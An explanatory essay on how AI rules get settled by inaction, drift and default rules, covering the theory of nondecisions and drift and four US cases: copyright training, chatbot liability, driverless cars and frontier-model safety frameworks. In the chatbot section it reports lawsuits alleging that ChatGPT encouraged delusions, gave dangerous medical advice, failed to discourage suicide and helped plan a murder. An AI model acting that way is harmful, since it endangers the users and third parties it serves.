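# How AI governance outcomes get settled by inaction and drift

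## What nondecisions, policy drift and defaults are

AI governance is the body of laws, agency rules, court rulings, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of these rules are older than the technology they now govern. One example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 U.S. law that shields websites from most lawsuits over material that other people post on them. It has no provision on software that writes its own text. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from this protection. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate had not decided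 whether chatbot makers should have immunity, which left the question to judges applying the 1996 law.

In political science, policy inaction means not intervening on an issue within one's remit when a plausible intervention was available. The Senate had one available in 2023. A nondecision is an outcome that results when a person or procedure keeps a demand for change from reaching a decision. If the Senate had voted down the Hawley bill, the law would also have stayed the same, but that would have been a decision. A veto point is a stage at which one actor or body can stop a proposal, as Cruz could. The default rule is the rule that governs a question until somebody makes a new decision. Here, that rule is Section 230 as Congress left it. Policy drift is a change in a rule's effects that happens because its surroundings changed and the rule did not. A default can stay in force for decades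 without drifting if its surroundings don't change.

### Power over what reaches a decision

The theory of nondecisions grew out of a dispute over who runs American cities. By the early 1960s, sociologists who studied towns had repeatedly found that a few people held power, while political scientists had repeatedly found that it was spread widely. The leading political science study was Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), on New Haven, Connecticut. According to *Power* (1974), by the sociologist Lukes, Dahl examined a set of decisions in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had vetoed someone else's option and who had proposed an option that lost. He ranked the people with the highest share of successes as the most influential. Different people were the most influential in each area, so Dahl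 concluded that no single elite governed New Haven.

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that both elitists and pluralists started from assumptions that predetermined their findings. They described one face of power as the ability to win the decisions that people take, and the second as the ability to limit which issues reach a decision at all. A person or group, A, exercises the second face over B by building up values and institutional practices that confine public debate to matters harmless to A. B then never gets to raise the issue that would hurt A, so Dahl's tally of decisions misses this use of power.

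Counting wins is therefore misleading, because the sample contains only the issues that somebody let through. The follow-up article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), adds two more reasons. First, if a researcher credits everyone who takes part in a decision with some power, the finding that power is widespread follows from the definition. By that reasoning, a farmer who sells a thousandth of a percent of the wheat crop has power over the wheat price, just as General Motors has power over the price of cars. Second, winners may have chosen only issues they expected to win. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, they will all pass, but that doesn't prove the president has power over Congress.

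An institution's values, rules and procedures keep some issues out of politics by favouring certain issues and groups over others. Bachrach and Baratz call this the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Bachrach and Baratz remark that the bias often benefits a clear majority rather than a minority, as opponents of the Vietnam War knew from experience.

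A nondecision doesn't require a plot. One example comes from a sociological study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. Its school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept their grievances to themselves. Nobody ruled against them, and a researcher who counted Springdale's decisions would have found no school dispute.

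Bachrach and Baratz changed their view of how much intention a nondecision requires. In 1963 they distinguished nondecision-making from deciding not to act, because an existing bias can keep an issue down without anyone choosing that result. Critics objected that nobody can observe something that does not happen. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), the pair then defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the values or interests of the person who makes it. They allowed that defenders of the status quo may be unaware of any challenger, and that simply backing the established process can be enough. The book, as Lukes quotes it, says a demand for change can be stopped before anyone voices it, while it is still covert, before it reaches the body that could decide it or, failing all these, during implementation. Calling the last of these a nondecision stretches the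 term, since by then someone has made a decision and someone else is undoing it. The 1963 version fits a legislature's calendar or a committee's backlog better, because issues pile up there without anyone setting out to suppress them.

The 1962 article also gives an order for the analysis. The analyst first examines the institution's mobilization of bias, meaning its dominant values, its procedures and its customs about what counts as proper business. The analyst then asks which groups gain from that bias and which it handicaps, and after that how defenders of the status quo use or reshape those values and procedures to keep issues out. The last step is to study the decisions themselves, using much the same method as Dahl.

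For Dahl, an issue hardly existed until it had the attention of a good part of the political class. Bachrach and Baratz call an issue key if it challenges the power of those who dominate the process, whether or not it has reached the agenda. An analyst who starts from the list of votes therefore has no way to tell whether a key issue is missing from it. A Salt Lake Community College textbook notes that focusing on observable outcomes makes a case easier to analyse but draws attention to obvious uses of power and away from subtler ones.

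The standard account is somewhat unfair to Dahl. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the political scientist Baldwin points out that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and that Dahl wrote elsewhere about agenda control and the many faces of power. In one translation of a textbook, Dahl showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin concludes that the two sides disagreed far more about method and measurement than about what power is. The criticism of Dahl's method still stands, and anyone explaining why an AI bill stalled has to choose a method.

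Lukes proposed a third face of power. Bachrach and Baratz still looked for conflict, and presumed consensus where an observer could find no grievance, open or covert. But A can also prevail by shaping what B wants, through control of information, the mass media or schooling, so that no grievance ever forms. This is hard to prove. Lukes (2012) asks how an observer can know whether power produced people's acceptance of their situation. The observer also has to say what those people's real interests are. Baldwin raises this problem with a case that Lukes used, the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air. Their silence looks like domination only if cleaner air would have led to no job losses. In the second edition of his book, in 2005, Lukes conceded that everyone's interests are multiple and conflicting, and that power over people can serve those interests, as with seat belts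 or teaching. For the study of inaction, the third face works best as a caution. Silence is weak evidence of contentment, but a claim that somebody deliberately produced it needs evidence about how opinions formed.

### How a rule changes while its text stays the same

Blocking a new rule can also let the effects of the old one change as circumstances change. The political scientist Jacob Hacker described this in American social policy. Around 2000, most scholars of the welfare state agreed that it had survived the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s, because legislatures had repealed little of it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, objected that these scholars had repeated the pluralists' mistake of looking only at affirmative decisions. The programmes had stayed the same while jobs became less secure and families less stable, so they protected people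 against a smaller share of the risks they faced. Hacker called this drift, meaning a change in the operation or effect of a policy without a significant change in its structure.

Hacker gives the example of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which Congress passed in 1974 mainly to regulate pensions and other fringe benefits. A clause that drew almost no notice exempted from state regulation any health plan that an employer financed directly. The clause mattered little at the time because independent insurers ran most health plans and pooled the risks of many firms. Employers then rushed to finance their own plans to avoid state rules and sharing risk with other firms. The exemption repeatedly hindered states that tried to extend coverage to the uninsured. To preserve it, employers only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

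In this case the blocking was intended, though the original clause was not written to produce drift. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) makes intention part of the definition, limiting drift to rules that people deliberately hold in place. Hacker's earlier article and *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) do not require intention, since lawmakers may lack the votes to update a rule or have other priorities. The broader definition is the safer starting point, because the effects of an unchanged rule are usually easier to establish than anyone's motives. It also leaves open the direction of the change. Two of the four cases that Galvin and Hacker trace, welfare and federal disability insurance, expanded as they drifted.

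Galvin and Hacker give drift four features: the rule stays fixed and authoritative, its effects change, the changed effects create new problems, and the process tends to be slow and hard to see. The US federal minimum wage shows all four, with unusually clear figures.

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. The law doesn't adjust it for inflation, so each increase takes a new act of Congress. There have been 22 increases since 1938, according to *The Minimum Wage* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low* (2026), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, notes that the current gap between increases is the longest on record.

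The effect of the rule depends on what $7.25 buys. The index of consumer prices for all urban households stood at 215.351 in July 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2009), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put it at 337.511 for October 2026. Dividing the older figure by the newer one and multiplying by the wage gives its present worth in 2009 money:

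7.25 × (215.351 ÷ 337.511) = 4.63

The federal minimum wage has lost 36 percent of its real value since Congress last raised it. An employer would have to pay $11.36 today to match what $7.25 bought in July 2009, when the current amount took effect. Measuring from the wage's peak value in 1968 would show a larger loss. The minimum also lost value during earlier gaps between increases. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that it lost 30 percent of its real value in the 1980s and another 20 percent between the mid-1990s and 2007. Both times Congress eventually raised it, so drift can be undone, though a later raise does not repay the workers who earned less in the meantime.

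New problems are conditions that a good number of politically relevant people regard as harmful, and people disagree about whether the federal minimum wage has created one. CEPR observes that the federal minimum now officially counts as a poverty wage and is still the effective minimum in 20 states. Bourne and Miller (2026), in *The $7.25 Minimum Wage Myth*, a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, reply that most workers no longer depend on it. Thirty states and the District of Columbia have higher minimums. The average minimum wage where people lived, weighted by working-age population, rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13 in 2026, a gain of 8 percent after inflation. Both sets of figures can be right, because the federal rule has drifted a long way while most states have set higher minimums of their own. Groups that lose by drift often turn to the states in this way. An analyst should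 report both, because the federal loss alone overstates the harm to the average worker, and the average hides states such as Mississippi and Georgia, where the federal minimum still applies.

Drift is slow. Between September and October 2026 consumer prices rose 0.2 percent, which took about a cent an hour off the real value of the minimum wage. No newspaper reports a loss of one cent, and no member of Congress voted for it. Anyone who objects to the accumulated loss has to argue from what the wage would be if Congress had kept it up to date, and Galvin and Hacker think such arguments seldom move voters unless activists or politicians press them. By the time the loss is obvious, those who gain from it may be too strong to dislodge. Drift is harder to identify in rules that, unlike the minimum wage, are not set in dollars.

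### Conversion and layering

Conversion, like drift, leaves a rule's text in place. In drift, the rule keeps its meaning while circumstances change around it, whereas conversion happens when someone with authority over the rule reinterprets it to serve a new purpose. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress passed it to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal judges that union organizing was in restraint of trade too.

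Unlike drift, layering requires a new rule, added beside an old one, that changes how the old one works. State minimum wages are layered on the federal one, and conservatives in Congress layered tax subsidies for private retirement accounts on public pensions they could not cut.

Hacker also predicts which kind of change will occur, based on how easily those who apply a rule can bend it to other ends and how easily the political system allows a new one to pass. Full revision, the fourth possibility, requires that both bending the old rule and passing a new one be easy.

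| | Existing rule is hard to reinterpret | Existing rule is easy to reinterpret |
|---|---|---|
| New law is hard to pass | Drift: public programmes protect against fewer of the risks people face | Conversion: employers restructure workplace benefits that the tax code subsidizes |
| New law is easier to pass | Layering: tax breaks for private retirement accounts grow up beside public pensions | Revision: Congress replaces the main cash welfare programme in 1996 |

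The chatbot question can go in any of these directions. The 1996 law drifts if its text and interpretation stay the same while more and more of what people read online comes from software. Judges convert it if they extend a shield for hosts of other people's words to companies whose own products write the words. A separate statute on chatbot liability would be a layer. On Hacker's grid, a short, general provision under a divided Congress is a candidate for conversion, so the courts are the place to watch. Galvin and Hacker warn that drift and conversion often overlap in practice, so the same rule may well show both.

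### Who makes the rules for AI

Several kinds of body make rules for AI, and each can fail to act in its own way. Legislatures pass statutes such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, or fail to when a bill dies in committee or a session runs out. Agencies mostly work from older mandates. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers about it. An agency can leave guidance in draft for years or bring no cases. Courts rule only on disputes that litigants bring, and a settlement can end a case before a judge rules on the question. Standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, which write Europe's technical standards, supply detail that statutes leave out, so a late standard can hold up a law that relies on it. Companies write usage policies and safety commitments, and can let them go out of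 date without consulting anyone. When one of these bodies does nothing, the question usually passes to another. The Senate's inaction on the Hawley bill left chatbot liability to judges and to the companies' own terms of service. Anyone who alleges policy inaction therefore has to name the body, its remit and the action it could have taken.

### The steps of an analysis

Bachrach and Baratz ask early on who gains from an institution's bias. With drift that question has to wait, because the gains and losses depend on how far the effects of the rule have moved, and nobody can judge that before knowing which rule is in force. For a question about AI that seems to have settled itself, the work goes in this order:

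1. Find the default rule, the one that governs the question while nobody decides, and work out what it leads to in practice.
2. Establish whether anyone asked for a change and met an obstacle. If nobody raised the issue, there may be inaction but there is no case yet for a nondecision.
3. Trace how the demand stopped: at which veto point, under which procedure, or through a start date that officials moved.
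4. Measure the drift by comparing what the rule achieves now with what it achieved, or what its makers meant it to achieve, when they adopted it.
5. Work out who gains and who loses from leaving the rule alone, including people who never took part in the dispute.
6. Look for early signs of drift in rules that still work, since updating is easier before anyone has built a business on the gap.
7. Judge whether to wait or to force a decision. Existing law sometimes handles a new technology perfectly well, and a statute that lawmakers rush through can itself become the next rule that nobody manages to change.

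## Finding the rule that applies when nobody acts

An analysis of inaction starts with the default rule, because the consequences of waiting depend on what stays in force in the meantime. Even without a statute about AI, a company still owes reasonable care to people its AI system might injure, and it still answers to regulators if it deceives its customers. People often skip this step by calling an AI issue "unregulated", when they usually mean only that no legislature has passed a statute about AI.

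In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) gives an example from lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to state their reasons when they turn someone down. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that this barred lenders from using models too opaque to produce specific reasons. Lenders therefore had a rule on AI even though Congress had passed nothing on AI in credit. The duty to give reasons is in the statute, so it would still bind lenders if the bureau withdrew its reading.

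The philosopher Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people who work on ethics and policy tend to underestimate the reach of existing regulation, such as product liability. He adds that digital products often lack such protection, or that it is hard to enforce. A claimant has to identify the responsible company, prove what it did, find a court that accepts the case and get it to enforce its decision. A rule can therefore apply on paper but seldom have any effect, so a description of the default has to cover both the rule and how it works in practice.

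Contracts and company policies fill much of the remaining space. Where there are none, the default is permission: in most legal systems people may do whatever no law forbids, and they pay for the harm if a court later finds them liable. Four questions are usually enough to write the default down:

1. **Which rule applies today?** Look past statutes that mention AI to general statutes, judge-made law, contracts and company policies, and pick out the rule that would settle a dispute tomorrow.
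2. **When did its makers write it, and for what?** The answer gives the baseline for measuring drift later.
3. **Who decides under it?** Name the judge, agency or company, and also whoever has to start the process, since a judge cannot rule until somebody sues.
4. **What does another year without a decision change?** Deadlines may pass, or people may come to depend on a product. Sometimes the honest answer is "very little".

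### Training on copyrighted works

AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of which belongs to someone else. Congress has not legislated on whether they need permission, so the rule that applies is fair use, a defence in the Copyright Act of 1976 that excuses some unlicensed copying. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Judges had developed the doctrine since the nineteenth century. When Congress wrote it into the Act, the drafters gave examples of fair purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and were not thinking of software trained on whole libraries.

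Federal judges are deciding, one suit at a time, whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), a running count on a specialist website, listed 128 US copyright suits against AI companies by July 19, 2026. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarizes two of the main rulings, both from the same federal district in northern California. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a general library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued their case poorly. Both rulings date from June 2025, and both judges limited them to the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training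 Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Copyright Office had also left the question open that May, when it reported that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not.

Some of the lawsuits then ended in settlements. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) reported that the judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported final approval in July 2026. The deal ended the case before an appeals court could review the finding that training is fair use. Other authors and companies can use the amount as a reference in negotiations, but the deal sets no precedent. By July 2026, one of three record companies had settled with the music generator Suno, and two of three had settled with its rival Uncharted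 Labs.

The first appeals ruling came on September 29, 2026, from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair, because Ross used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Weeks earlier, Ross had pointed the judges to a Justice Department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters had replied that the statement did not support fair use (Law360, *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). Executive officials can thus try to influence the default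 without making a rule.

The decision's reach is disputed. Ross's product found existing court opinions and wrote nothing, and the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) argues for the claim in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, but he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, while many of the largest suits are in New York and California. In those two states, the deciding issue will be whether generative models help people create new expression or substitute for the works that trained them, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's outlook, *The Open Questions in US Generative AI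 Copyright Litigation* (2026).

Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had still not settled the copyright dispute over AI training as of November 5, 2026. Another year will bring more rulings, but some copyright owners who are waiting for the law to become clear will run out of time to sue, because they have three years once a claim arises.

### Harm done by chatbots

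The Hawley bill's failure left judges to decide whether Section 230's protection for websites extends to chatbots. If it does, most suits over what chatbots write fail at the start. Otherwise, ordinary state law applies: negligence, consumer protection statutes against deception, and product liability, which judges gave its modern form in the mid-twentieth century for manufactured goods. So far judges have leaned towards ordinary law. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported in June that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots and that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone.

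State attorneys general have since become the most active plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, in an 83-page complaint that also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states followed on October 14. Their main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. The eight suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they amount to one legal argument in eight courts, and the number of states somewhat overstates the case against the company.

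Private plaintiffs rely more on negligence. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings such cases, announced three new suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Another complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped a North Carolina woman plan her husband's murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. A woman also sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To resolve such disputes, courts will have to apply old law on when one party must answer for another's crime, which developed in cases where the defendant had not been in conversation with the criminal.

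Some of these cases will probably move closer to trial over the next year. Others may settle, as happened with the chatbot company Character.AI, and each settlement removes a chance for a judge to say what the law is.

### Driverless cars

No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale in the United States. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. The agency can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a defect. Because every driver in 1966 was a person, federal standards covered equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and the states tested whether people could drive.

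Driving software falls between these two jobs. A company can install its system in a car that already meets the standards, keep the steering wheel and pedals, and run it in any state that allows it, without first proving to a federal official that the software drives well. A car with no steering wheel is harder to certify because some of the standards assumed hand controls and a driver's seat. Its maker may need an exemption, which the law caps at 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised the cap and created federal rules for automated driving. The Senate version never reached a floor vote, and later bills have failed too.

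Manufacturers and states that issue permits make these decisions instead, as do federal investigators and courts after a crash. Dickinson describes two of the lawsuits. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a driver died when his car, on Autopilot, steered into a highway barrier. The plaintiffs blamed the car's design, and Tesla blamed the driver's inattention. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a motorcyclist sued after a self-driving test vehicle hit him, and the parties disputed how much the human safety driver had contributed to the crash. Each additional year under the 1966 law puts more vehicles on the road under differing state permits, so any later federal standard would have to deal with a larger fleet already in service.

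### The safety of the most capable models

Some risks from advanced AI, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, have not yet led to an injury that anyone could sue over. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable models there, but no federal statute in the United States does the same. The nearest thing to a rule is each company's safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities, describes how the company tests for them and commits it to safeguards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

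A company can rewrite its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, narrows this freedom a little by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They still choose what goes into the framework and may change it, provided they publish the new version with their reasons.

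Deception law also applies to company promises. The October suits against OpenAI cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which the states allege was part of a false appearance of safety. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. If the states win, companies that break public safety promises will face legal risk, which may lead them to keep their promises or to make fewer.

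Each year without a statute, companies release another round of models under whatever version of their frameworks is then current. A decision has become somewhat more likely. The midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the mixture of state laws to outlast the elections but think a federal standard could follow. Congress has already fought over whether to override the state laws.

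| Issue | Rule in late 2026 | When and for what | Who decides | What another year changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted works | Fair use | 1976, from older case law, for uses such as criticism and teaching | Federal judges, suit by suit, and parties who settle | More rulings; some claims expire; companies train more models on disputed works |
| Harm done by chatbots | State negligence, product liability and consumer protection law, unless Section 230 applies | Mid-twentieth century, for manufactured goods; 1996, for websites that host other people's posts | Judges and juries, once a victim or attorney general sues | Cases move towards trial or settlement while more people use chatbots |
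| Driverless cars | Makers' self-certification, plus state permits and liability after a crash | 1966, for cars with human drivers | Makers first, then state officials, federal investigators and courts | More cars operate under differing state rules |
| Safety of the most capable models (US) | Companies' own frameworks, which California requires the largest developers to publish and follow | From 2023, for risks that companies identified themselves | The company | Companies release new models and may revise the frameworks |

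All four issues have a default, so none is unregulated in the ordinary sense. The issues differ in how independent the decision-makers are of those the rule binds. Anthropic had to persuade a judge. A carmaker certifies its own cars, but a federal agency can recall them. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, writes the standard it must meet and judges whether it has met it.

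### The argument that existing law is enough

Some scholars think legislatures should leave most such defaults alone. Dickinson, who calls his article a defence of doing less, argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs new law for new technology, and that any change should be "rare, modest, and general".

Dickinson starts from the point that general rules on negligence, fraud and contract concern how people treat one another, whatever tools they use. The example that looks hardest is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, and Meta's Llama model falsely placed the activist Robby Starbuck at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. The law has never required the defendant to have composed the words, so it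 can apply even though no person wrote either statement. In 1983 a Georgia court found a possible libel where a phone company had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson concludes that a developer is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learned of it and kept publishing it.

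Opaque systems are more difficult. Suppose a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause could be the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems, and the victim may be unable to prove which. Dickinson finds several answers in existing law and scholarship:

- Courts can change nothing, so that a victim who cannot prove fault relies on insurance.
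- They can impose strict liability, under which the maker pays for the injury without proof of fault.
- They can apply *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. The defendant then has to show that it took adequate care. In 2013 a federal judge let a suit over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug.
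- They can adopt a test from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average of everyone who performs it, people and AI systems together.

Diamantis's test has a property that matters for drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 10 injuries per ten million miles, that automated ones cause 4, and that the weights are each group's share of the driving. When each does half of it, a system passes if it causes fewer than

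0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

injuries over that distance. Once automated systems do nine-tenths of the driving, the limit falls to

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

The standard tightens as the technology spreads, without any legislature having to amend it. Applying it would require reliable figures on harm for each task, which a single crash victim is unlikely to have.

Dickinson also argues that laws about particular technologies do damage. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says the knowledge needed for good rules is scattered among millions of people, and much of it cannot be passed on. To regulate driverless cars well, legislators would need to understand the sensors, local road quality, traffic habits and how much risk each person accepts. They would turn to the industry for help, and the industry would steer them towards rules that suit established companies. The rules would be hard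 to revise, because US agencies must do so much analysis and prepare for so many legal challenges that they often avoid making new rules. A broad standard such as "reasonable care" lets judges take account of facts that nobody foresaw. He admits that precise rules are sometimes useful, since most drivers would rather see a posted speed limit than a ban on driving unreasonably fast.

Dickinson's history of the elevator is less convincing. Courts first handled elevator accidents through ordinary negligence law. Legislatures then passed detailed statutes, some of them silly. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson presents this as a warning. But early statutes also dealt with rope strength and brakes, and elevators achieved the long safety record he mentions while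 such rules were in force. The history cannot show that elevators would have become as safe without those rules.

### Testing it on the four cases

The copyright example supports Dickinson on the substance. The Third Circuit treated a dispute over AI training as an ordinary one and resolved it with old principles. Whether generative models replace the works they learn from is partly a factual question, and lawsuits are producing evidence on it that Congress would have lacked in 2023.

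The same case weakens Dickinson's argument on speed and certainty. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and the appeals ruling came six years later. Ross had closed its platform in 2021 because of the cost of the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), so the ruling came five years too late for the start-up to plan around it. General wording also delays the need to update a law without removing it. Dickinson himself notes that Congress tried to make the 1976 Act neutral between technologies, and that home video recorders and streaming still caused disputes its drafters had not foreseen.

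Someone can believe that existing law is enough for chatbots and still support a new statute. Negligence, product liability and deception law seem able to handle most of the claims against OpenAI. The main threat to that result is Section 230, which Dickinson treats as the kind of mistake he warns about, a special rule that protects online companies but not their offline equivalents. If a high court extended it to chatbots, Congress would have to act to restore the general law. The Hawley bill would have done this in advance, so a legislator who accepts Dickinson's argument could have voted for it. Lawsuits can also show lawmakers which problems may deserve a statute. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) thinks that Florida's suit does this and also gives other plaintiffs a model to copy.

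For driverless cars, the argument covers compensation after a crash, where courts have all the options on Dickinson's list, but not which cars may go on the road. On that question, the default is a set of detailed equipment standards from an era of human drivers, and doing less leaves them in force. They can be too lax for software in an ordinary car and too strict for a car without a steering wheel. Dickinson's account of how detailed rules become outdated is therefore a reason to revise these standards.

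Dickinson's argument is weakest for frontier safety. He wants the law to respond after a harm occurs, which works when the harm is limited, a victim can trace it to a company and the company can pay. A catastrophe could meet none of these conditions, and the prospect of damages does little to deter a company from risking a loss many times larger than its assets. His warning about industry influence is also weaker here, because under the present default the companies write the rules themselves.

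His remaining point, about ignorance, is serious. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards will prove right, and a statute that fixed them now could lock in poor choices. California's law partly addresses this, although it is a technology-specific statute of the kind he distrusts. It lets developers choose their safeguards and makes it unlawful not to follow them, so the state can act before anyone is hurt.

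## Telling a blocked issue from one nobody raised

A default rule can survive because somebody blocked an attempt to replace it or because nobody tried. The statute book looks the same either way, so anyone who claims that an AI rule is missing because somebody blocked it needs other evidence. In the 1970s, political scientists argued at length over whether such evidence exists.

### The dispute over evidence

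Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argued that the concept of a nondecision involves unrealistic assumptions about political life, that it calls for data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the data researchers can get do not support sensible conclusions about who holds power. He also noted that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had yet done field research explicitly on nondecisions.

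Some of Wolfinger's examples suggest that fear can also make powerful people keep quiet or give way, though accounts of the second face of power tend to treat silence as a condition of the weak. In Seattle, most of the businessmen whom a researcher had identified as the city's power structure favoured a right-to-work law, which would have limited the power of unions, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed. In Springdale, the small town whose school administrators kept their grievances to themselves, a community club regularly prodded the village board. The board gave way once the club had enough support for a proposal, because board members feared a rival slate at the next election.

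Bachrach and Baratz made their own data collection harder because they thought that questioning people directly would be of little use. They reasoned that those involved might be unaware of a nondecision, want to hide it or be preoccupied with defeat. Their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, drew on fieldwork in Baltimore, including a survey of residents. But Wolfinger found that they hardly used the survey and didn't describe who received the city's benefits and who bore its burdens, even though they had told other researchers to start with that question.

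He objected most to the book's definition, under which, as he read it, decision-makers commit a nondecision every time they win. No case could disprove a concept this broad. The Baltimore examples included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. The book even counted the main business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision, because that support deepened the split between middle-class and militant Black residents.

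The most difficult objection, which Wolfinger makes, is that when a theory predicts that people with certain interests will protest and they don't, their silence doesn't show whether somebody's power kept them quiet or the theory is wrong. Lukes answers that this turns a difficulty of method into a claim about the world, since power may be present even where nobody can prove it. He adds that every claim about power, including Dahl's, depends on a counterfactual about what people would otherwise have done. In an open conflict, researchers can base the counterfactual on the losers' demands. Where people are silent, researchers have to justify it independently and also identify the mechanism that kept people from acting.

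Frey's *Comment* (1971), in the same journal issue as Wolfinger's article, had proposed much the same procedure. The researcher first shows that people could be expected to try to influence the outcome, then looks for what prevented them. The expectation can come from an explicit theory of behaviour or from a comparison with similar places where people did speak up. Comparison is the better way to resolve Wolfinger's dilemma. If people in a similar town with a similar grievance made the demand, the theory is right about at least some people like them, and the researcher can then look at how the towns differ.

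Frey also noticed that *Power and Poverty* defines a nondecision in two ways, first as a decision that results in the suppression of a challenge and then as an attempt to keep an issue from being decided. The difference matters for claims about lobbying. A company's campaign against an AI bill fits the second definition, but to say that the campaign killed the bill, one has to show that the bill would otherwise have gone forward.

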